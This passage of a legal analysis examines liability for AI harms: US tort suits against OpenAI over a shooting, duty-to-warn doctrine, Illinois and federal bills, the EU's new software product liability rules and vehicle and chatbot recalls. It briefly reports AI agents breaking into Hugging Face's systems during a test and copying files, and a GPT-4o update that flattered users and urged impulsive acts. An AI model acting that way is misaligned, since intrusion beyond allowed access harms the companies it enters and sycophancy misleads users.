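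Other differences favor OpenAI. A chatbot's answer does not inflict the injury itself, as a gun does, and has no effect until someone acts on it. Hunters, novelists, students and worried parents may ask some of the same questions as a killer, and the law generally leaves people free to publish the answers. A librarian who helped the gunman find a book would not normally be liable for the shooting, but one who had heard months of increasingly alarming questions would be in a more difficult position. The plaintiffs' allegations are closer to that second case.

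Joshi and Mall both claim negligent entrustment, which can make someone liable for supplying a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court applied the rule to a shop that sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. OpenAI usually knows very little about a new user, so opening an account would rarely count as negligent entrustment. But unlike a shop, OpenAI supplies its service again with every reply, and it should know more about the user as the conversation continues. Keeping an account open after a reviewer had read a credible threat would be the closest equivalent to selling a gun to a visibly drunk customer.

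The rule fits less well in two other respects. It traditionally covers physical objects, so OpenAI can repeat its argument that ChatGPT is not a product. The injury also normally results from use of the thing supplied, but here the gunman injured people with a gun and allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare.

A knowing sale is harder to prove. Mall accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, and says the company had actual knowledge of the plan because the plan was in the chat logs. That is true only if storing a message counts as knowing its contents. Courts usually ask what people at the company knew, so Mall would have a much better claim if an employee had read the messages. She argues alternatively that OpenAI was willfully blind. For that, she would need evidence that people there suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, not just that they failed to look.

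The Supreme Court's decisions on Twitter and Smith & Wesson also make this claim difficult. Mall can reply that Twitter was passive, while ChatGPT wrote individual answers for the gunman, but that difference shows assistance rather than knowledge.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned the knowing sale of information. The families of three people murdered in Maryland sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had used. For the purposes of its motion, the publisher conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit. An AI company that advertised an unrestricted model to people planning crimes would be in a similar position, but nothing reported about OpenAI comes close to that.

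The comparison with guns works better for models that people download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot read users' conversations with the model or cut off a dangerous user, so it is in much the same position as a gun manufacturer after a sale.

### A duty to warn, from therapists to chatbots

In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

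Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or under professional standards should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, an exception to the general rule about other people's crimes.

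A court would have to extend *Tarasoff* considerably to cover OpenAI.

- Relationship: A therapist accepts a patient and has professional training in judging danger. OpenAI offers the same service to hundreds of millions of people, though some of them confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist.
- Knowledge: The psychologist heard the threat himself. Perhaps no human at OpenAI read the gunman's messages before the shooting.
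- Victim: Tarasoff was identifiable, while the people at Florida State were members of a crowd. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill some unspecified child in his neighborhood. OpenAI could not have warned Chabba personally, but it could have called the police.
- State law: A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. Florida has since required psychiatrists to report certain imminent threats to the police, but that law does not cover AI companies.

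The plaintiffs are therefore unlikely to win on *Tarasoff* alone. Mall's other argument is that OpenAI took on a duty by choosing to monitor conversations. Under the usual rule for such undertakings, she would have to show that careless monitoring increased the danger, that someone relied on the monitoring, or that OpenAI had taken over a duty somebody else owed to the victims. None of these will be easy to show. The argument could also discourage monitoring, because a company that never monitored conversations would not take on this duty. Courts could reduce that problem by treating a failure to monitor as possible negligence too.

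Even a good monitoring system would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users would raise about 10,000 false alarms, more than 1,000 for each real plan it catches. A duty to report every flagged conversation would overwhelm the police and expose thousands of innocent people to investigation. It might also stop people with violent thoughts from talking about them, a concern that therapists raised in *Tarasoff*.

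Once human review has left few enough cases for the police to investigate, the number of false alarms is a poor excuse for not reporting them. Mall alleges that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI staff discussed about ten users whose conversations involved extreme violence, and that senior leaders decided not to report most of them, citing privacy. One of those users later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed that user's account but did not alert the police before the attack.

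Those discussions took place after the Florida shooting, so they cannot show what OpenAI knew in April 2025. They suggest a workable rule, under which a company must take reasonable care once a human reviewer has seen a specific and credible threat. That rule would help victims in a case like Tumbler Ridge much more than it would help Joshi or Mall, unless evidence shows that someone reviewed the Florida conversations in time.

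### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect developers of "frontier" models from liability. It defines these as models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The protection covers only "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a human did it.

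To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a careless developer that published both documents would not have to pay.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying that it focused on the most serious risks. The company also wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that publishing safety information should not free a company from liability. The bill does not appear to have become law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

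| | 2005 gun Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets protection | Manufacturers and sellers of guns, ammunition and parts | Developers of the most expensive AI models |
| Harm covered | Harm of any size from criminal or unlawful misuse | Only very large harms, including some the model causes on its own |
| What the company must do | Manufacturers need take no particular precaution | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report |
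| Reckless companies | Protected unless an exception applies | Not protected |
| Status | In force nationwide | Apparently not enacted |

SB 3444 is narrower than the gun Act and requires more of companies. It would not protect OpenAI in the Florida cases, because they involved far fewer than 100 victims. It would not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face either, unless the damage was at least $1 billion.

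But the bill protects companies in the cases where carelessness does the most harm. If a careless developer's model helped someone build a chemical weapon, the developer could be liable for an attack that injured 50 people but not for one that injured 150. Supporters can reply that a company could not pay for the largest disasters anyway, and that the exception for recklessness still gives it a reason to be careful. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for a $1 billion disaster, and the exception would not help the victims if the company was careless but not reckless.

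The publication requirement is also a weak safeguard because it does not ensure that the protocol is any good. It might still help victims, since a developer that published a protocol and then knowingly ignored it would find it harder to deny recklessness.

### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress could go further than Illinois because a valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state law, including the tort law that most AI plaintiffs rely on.

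In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States kept passing AI laws, according to Levy (2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

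On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models"; the bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It also calls for twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

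Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). None that would override state AI liability law appears to have passed by early December. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, maintains that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State*, 2026). A president acting alone cannot, but an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it that power.

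It is unclear whether a law like the June draft would block suits such as Joshi's. Negligence law applies to everyone and does not "target" AI, so the most natural reading would allow those suits. But OpenAI could argue that a verdict against ChatGPT's design would in effect regulate how it trains its models. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a burst heart catheter, when it held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked injury suits that would impose them. Congress could avoid the same dispute over AI by stating whether victims can still sue.

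## The European Union's new product liability rules for software

OpenAI is asking the court in the Florida cases to rule that ChatGPT is not a product. That argument will soon be much harder to make in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) classifies software, including AI systems, as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. The rules cover products that first reach the market after December 8, 2026.

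A directive requires member states to pass matching national laws. On most points, this one does not allow national laws to be stricter or more lenient than its own rules.

### Why software needed new rules

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since a 1985 directive. That directive covered "movables", and lawyers disagreed about whether the term included downloaded software. In the recitals, the explanatory preamble to the new Directive, EU lawmakers concede that the meaning of "product" had become uncertain and that victims had trouble getting evidence about complicated technology.

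In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, much as American judges had held about the mushroom guide. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

The new Directive establishes that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud and whether customers buy a copy or subscribe. It keeps the court's rule that information is not a product, so it does not cover e-books, media files or bare source code.

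A chatbot's harmful answer could fit either description. If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe, the company will say the complaint is about information, like the one about the horseradish. The victim can reply that the recitals exclude the content of files, and that this answer did not exist until the software produced it. The victim seems to have the better argument, since the lawmakers were worried about software that causes damage "through its execution". But the recitals only guide courts, and the question is open.

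Volunteers who publish free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are not liable under the Directive, even if they upload it to a public repository. The Directive does apply if the supplier charges for the software or takes users' personal data in exchange, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security or its compatibility with other programs. If a manufacturer builds the volunteers' code into a product it sells, the manufacturer is liable for defects in that code.

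A harder case is a company that gives away a powerful model to attract customers to its paid services. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, tentatively doubts that a business offering a free tool on its own website could use the exemption. The same doubt would apply to the company's model, since a free product can still be commercial.

### An accident with a home assistant

Suppose Lena, a freelance translator in Hamburg, buys a new AI home assistant in January 2027. It is made by a German company and relies on a language model that an American developer runs in the cloud. The assistant can control the heating and the electric stove. In March 2028 the company installs an update overnight. A week later Lena asks the assistant to warm up the kitchen, and it switches on the stove. She puts her hand on a hot burner, and a dish towel catches fire. The fire destroys her laptop.

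The Directive covers only damage suffered by human beings, though heirs or an insurer that has already paid can take over a claim. Lena does not need a contract with the company to claim, so a neighbor who burned a hand in the same kitchen could claim too.

| Lena's loss | Can she recover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Medical bills, and translation fees she could not earn while her hand healed | Yes, because they result from a personal injury |
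| Pain | Yes, if national law compensates pain |
| Fear of being in the kitchen | Only if it amounts to medically recognized damage to her psychological health |
| The laptop, which she used for work and at home | Yes; the Directive excludes only property used exclusively for work |
| Family photographs stored on it | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| Clients' documents stored on it | No, because she used them professionally |
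| The assistant itself, if the fire destroyed it | No |

Under the 1985 directive, she would also have had to pay for the first 500 euros of property damage herself, but Januschewsky notes that the new rules remove this deductible. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany's draft law allowed compensation for pain under the country's general rules.

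Under the EU rule on psychological harm, someone whose chatbot encouraged delusions could claim for a diagnosed illness without the physical injury that New York law requires. The recitals require harm that affects the person's general health and could need treatment, so ordinary distress is not enough.

A person who has only lost money cannot claim under the Directive either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes. The Directive forbids companies to exclude liability for injuries by contract, but it does not prohibit a clause like JPMorgan's, because a bad trade harms neither a person's body nor their property.

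### Whether the assistant was defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and Lena does not have to propose a safer design. The court asks what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not what Lena expected. It also considers foreseeable misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration or by the way children behave. A warning about possible mistakes would not make an unsafe assistant safe.

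The court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. Showing that nobody programmed the assistant to confuse the stove with the heating is therefore unlikely to help the company much.

If the company fixes the fault the next day, the fix does not by itself prove that the old version was defective. A court can treat a recall as evidence of a defect, but cannot presume a defect from the recall alone.

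### Which companies Lena can sue

Lena can sue the German company as the manufacturer. She could sue it even if another firm had built the device, as long as the German company had put its name on it. She can also sue the American developer if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. If both are liable, she can collect the full amount from either.

The developer has a defense if the fault lay in the assistant's design or in the German company's instructions. For example, if the model correctly produced a command to turn on the heating but the company's own software sent it to the stove, only the German company has to pay, much as a supplier of good motors is not liable for a saw without a guard.

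For a product from outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative are also liable. If there is neither, the victim can claim against a firm that stores and ships the product. A shop is liable only if, within a month of the victim's request, it fails to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier. These rules work better for physical goods than for downloaded software. An American developer that sells an app directly to consumers may have no importer or warehouse in Europe. Unless it has appointed a representative, the victim may have to pursue a claim abroad.

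A company can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product and then supplying it. Retraining a downloaded model for a more dangerous purpose could count as such a modification if the original developer had not foreseen the change and it increased the risk.

### What Lena still has to prove

Lena has to prove the defect, her losses and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company has to disclose relevant evidence. That could include the device's logs, tests of the update and complaints from other customers. The judge limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, protects trade secrets, and can require the company to present technical records in an understandable form. American plaintiffs are used to this kind of access, but it is new in much of Europe. According to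 Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules.

Article 10 then requires courts to presume some facts in Lena's favor.

- Defect: The court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. It also does so if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
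- Causation: If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- Excessive difficulty: Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. The court then presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as Lena shows that what she cannot prove is likely.

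Lena's simplest argument is that the assistant obviously malfunctioned. The lawmakers' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, like the one that injured Gladys Escola. But Lena must first prove that the assistant switched on the stove. She loses if the logs show that somebody turned the knob by hand, but if they show a command from the assistant, she can probably win without explaining anything about the model.

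The presumption for difficult cases would help Lena if the logs were ambiguous. She might show that dozens of other customers had reported stoves switching on since the update. She would not have to explain how the model works, or even why it is hard to explain. The presumption is a bigger concession in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, than in the United States, where "more likely than not" is already the ordinary standard.

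The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions may also help less when a family blames a chatbot for a suicide, because it is often the person's state of mind that is hard to prove, rather than how the software works. The family could argue that this also counts as an excessive difficulty, since Article 10 gives technical and scientific complexity as the main example but does not exclude others. They would still have to show that the chatbot was a likely cause.

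### Updates and the development-risk defense

The company will point out that the assistant worked properly when Lena bought it. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use that defense if the defect came from software under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The company wrote and installed the update, so the defense fails. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a cloud service is as long as the service runs.

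The company has a better chance with the development-risk defense. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. What its own engineers knew is irrelevant. For a product still under the manufacturer's control, the recitals refer to knowledge during the whole period of control. On that reading, the company could not rely on the state of knowledge in January 2027 if researchers had learned how to find the fault by March 2028. But Article 11 refers to the time of sale "or" the period of control, so companies may still argue for the earlier date.

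AI developers may argue that some failures are undiscoverable because a model can receive too many different requests to test them all. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 rules, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors already knew that some donated blood was infected. The High Court rejected the defense because the risk was known, even though nobody could tell which bags carried the virus. Developers likewise know that language models sometimes misread instructions. If other European courts follow this reasoning, the defense will protect companies from liability for new kinds of failure but rarely for familiar ones.

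Whether the defense is available also depends on the country. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to, while Germany keeps it for most products. Traynor's insurance argument supports Finland's choice. The usual argument for the defense is that without it, companies might hold back new products, since no amount of research would protect them from liability.

Lena's own carelessness could reduce her award, for example if she had ignored a smoke alarm. If a hacker had exploited a weakness in a defective assistant, the company would still owe her the full amount.

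She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right also expires ten years after the assistant reached the market, or 25 years for an injury that is slow to appear. If the update substantially modified the assistant, the ten years start again from the update.

That treatment of updates could bring older software under the new law. The 1985 rules still apply to products already on the market, but under the recitals a substantially modified product counts as new. A chatbot released in 2024 might therefore come under the Directive when its developer replaces its underlying model.

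### Why Hugging Face would have no claim

Hugging Face could not use these rules against OpenAI even if the July break-in had happened after they took effect, because it is a company and its servers and repositories are business property and data. The agents also copied files, but the lawmakers distinguish leaked data from destroyed data, so an individual customer whose dataset was only copied would need another law, such as the EU's data-protection rules. OpenAI could also argue that it had never put its research prototype on the market, although one of the other models was already public.

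Excluding businesses makes sense when a company has bought the software, because it could have negotiated a warranty or chosen another supplier. It makes less sense for Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the test and no chance to refuse the risk.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed separately in 2022, would have given such companies some help. It covered claims based on fault, and businesses could have used it as well as individuals. Victims would still have had to prove carelessness, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that the carelessness led to what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

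Victims whom the product rules don't cover therefore depend on national fault law, which varies by country. Germany's main fault rule protects listed interests such as health and property, so it usually doesn't compensate purely financial losses. French law in principle compensates any damage caused by someone's fault. A company with Hugging Face's losses might therefore recover more under French law than under German law, but under either it would have to prove fault and causation under the ordinary rules.

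In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The new Directive already treats software much like the charger for consumers. She argued more strongly that a new law should cover testing and development, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, replied that Europe already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI. However, fines under that Act do not compensate people who are harmed.

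### Which member states are ready

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the law appeared in the official gazette on October 27, according to Januschewsky. When Reed Smith counted in August, eleven other states had drafts, including Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. France and Ireland had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. On December 4, Austria still had only a ministry draft.

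When a country is late in implementing the Directive, victims have a serious problem, because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Lena lived in Vienna and Austria had still not implemented it, the judge would have to interpret the old Austrian law in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allowed. She might also be able to sue Austria for the delay, but that is a poor substitute for a claim against the manufacturer.

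National laws will differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty. The Directive does not expressly permit that variation, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### England keeps the older rules for now

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into British law, still applies in England because Britain left the EU before the new Directive. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the Act covers physical products. English judges have struggled with software in other areas of law too. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), an appeal judge thought that a disk containing a faulty program counted as goods but the program alone did not.

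If Lena's accident happened in Leeds, her assistant would at least qualify as a physical device. But the company could defend itself by proving that the update introduced the defect after it had supplied the device. She would then probably have to show that the company had been negligent in writing or testing the update. She might be better off in Belfast, because Northern Ireland also has to implement the new Directive by December 9, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

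The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The commission opened a consultation on October 8, 2026, and expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027. Its provisional proposals, listed on its *Product liability* page, are close to the EU's rules. They would cover software and AI systems, allow compensation for lost data, and let courts presume a defect in cases of exceptional difficulty.

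The commission would also treat the design features of social media and other online platforms as products. The federal judge in California took this approach, but Judge Kuhl took the opposite one. English courts could then avoid much of the argument that American courts have had, though they would still have to separate a platform's features from its content.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on unintended AI harms, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which does not bind courts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce expects existing contract and tort law to govern most cases and to be flexible enough for new ones.

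The Taskforce is probably right that English judges can decide an AI case without a special statute. They can ask whether a company took reasonable care over an update, as they would with a car repair. But Lena would need the company's test results to answer that question, and perhaps an expert who charged more than her claim was worth.

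## Safety rules and recalls that act before a lawsuit

Lena could sue over her burned hand, but a lawsuit would do little to protect the next customer whose stove switched on by itself. Safety regulators can make a company fix a dangerous product, or stop selling it, before anyone sues. They have done this for decades with household goods and cars, and the EU now applies similar methods to AI.

### From the first injury report to a recall

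The US Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates most household goods, though not guns or cars, under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. It can set mandatory standards, such as the rule that a crib's slats be no more than 2⅜ inches apart so that a baby's body cannot slip between them. The commission must rely on an industry's voluntary standard instead if that standard would deal with the risk and most companies would probably follow it. If no feasible standard would protect the public, the commission can ban the product, as it did in the 1970s with household paint containing more than a trace of lead.

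An independent laboratory has to test children's products against the mandatory standards. For other goods, the manufacturer certifies its own compliance, and many products have no mandatory standard. The commission therefore relies on companies to report problems. A company must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, even if no one has been hurt yet. If it is unsure, it normally has ten working days to investigate.

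Peloton's Tread+, a treadmill that cost about $4,300, went through this process slowly.

- December 2018: Peloton began receiving reports that the machine had pulled people under its rear end.
- March 4, 2021: Peloton reported the problem to the commission. By then it knew of more than 150 incidents involving people, pets or objects, including 13 injuries and the death of a child.
- April 17, 2021: The commission warned people with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading.
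- May 5, 2021: Peloton gave in and recalled about 125,000 treadmills, offering full refunds.
- January 2023: Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for reporting late.

Peloton's report came more than two years after the first incidents, and the recall followed two months later. The commission also needed Peloton's agreement, because forcing a recall on an unwilling company requires a formal hearing that can take years. A refund for the treadmill doesn't compensate for injuries such as a child's broken bones.

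The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, imposes a broader duty on companies to sell consumers only safe products, even if no specific standard exists. Manufacturers must analyze a product's risks in advance, taking account of any ability it has to learn, and report serious accidents without undue delay. In a recall, they must normally offer a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, and they cannot play down the danger in the notice with words like "voluntary" or "precautionary". The regulation covers "items" and the American Act covers "articles". Both words clearly include Lena's home assistant, but it is less clear that they include a chatbot that comes without a device.

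### The Cruise and Waymo recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates American cars. It investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve new models before sale. Since 2021 it has also required companies with automated driving systems to report certain crashes, at first within a day and since June 2025 within five days.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a unit of General Motors. The car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then moved again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had mistaken the crash for a side collision, so it tried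 to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

After three weeks of studying driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, if each of the 950 vehicles in the recall drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such crash every two years and five a year. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26, two days after California suspended its permits. It recalled the software in early November, by which time it had an update that would have kept the car still.

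According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports to NHTSA, although it maintained that it had acted in good faith. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million over the incomplete reports (Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Losing California's permission to operate probably hurt it far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

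Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had more trouble making its fixes last. On September 22, 2025, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus but drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo updated the software by November 17, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

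The same thing happened on freeways. Waymo's chronology, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), begins with six cars driving into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on June 8. It owned all 3,871 affected vehicles, so it had no customers to notify, and it updated all the vehicles between June 16 and June 29.

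Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred them from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo stopped driving them on freeways in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no permanent fix by the end of the month, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

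None of those 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so no road worker had a personal injury claim, but California still acted. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, banning all its rides could lead to more injuries. Restricting only its freeway rides seems a sensible compromise, at least until Waymo can show that its next fix works.

Showing that may be difficult, because a few successful trips past one construction site prove little about the next, whereas an engineer can test a new treadmill guard by trying to push something under it. Waymo had also already installed the fix for another recall it filed on November 19, about police directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). So a software recall can be mainly a public record of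 a repair, which is useful if it lets the regulator check the repair later.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Before the release, some testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28.

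That was much faster than any of the recalls above, and no regulator ordered it. OpenAI also published more about its mistakes than most manufacturers do. But OpenAI alone decided what counted as a defect and whether the earlier version was safe enough to bring back. A carmaker has to describe the defect and the events that led to the recall, and then normally file eight quarterly progress reports, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in a letter about a 2025 recall. Families and regulators might have learned from similar reports about GPT-4o whether the problem had gone away.

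California has since required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law is mostly about catastrophic risks and loss of control, so developers would probably not have to report a chatbot that flatters people too much.

### The EU AI Act as a product safety law

The EU's AI Act adapts Europe's system for regulating products such as machinery and medical devices. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. AI safety components in certain regulated products can also be high-risk. Most other systems face light duties or none.

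Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The developer can do this itself for most of the listed uses, but AI in a product like a medical device may need an outside assessor. A system that follows an official European technical standard is presumed to comply. After the assessment, the developer applies the CE mark, as a toy manufacturer does.

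After the sale, the developer has to monitor the system and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test the system, and order a company to fix, withdraw or recall it.

Most of these duties are not yet in effect for high-risk systems. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), partly because companies still lacked the technical standards they needed, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

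| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | December 2, 2026 |
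| Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The dates for the new bans come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duty to report incidents involving such systems probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

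Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, a power that no American regulator clearly has over chatbots.

### How safety rules affect lawsuits

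Breaking a safety rule usually makes a company easier to sue. In many American states, an unexcused violation is negligence in itself if the rule exists to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. If a Waymo illegally passed a school bus and hit a child, and state law treated Waymo as the driver, the child's lawyer might not need any other proof of carelessness. The same violation would not help a cyclist the car hit a mile later. Other states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

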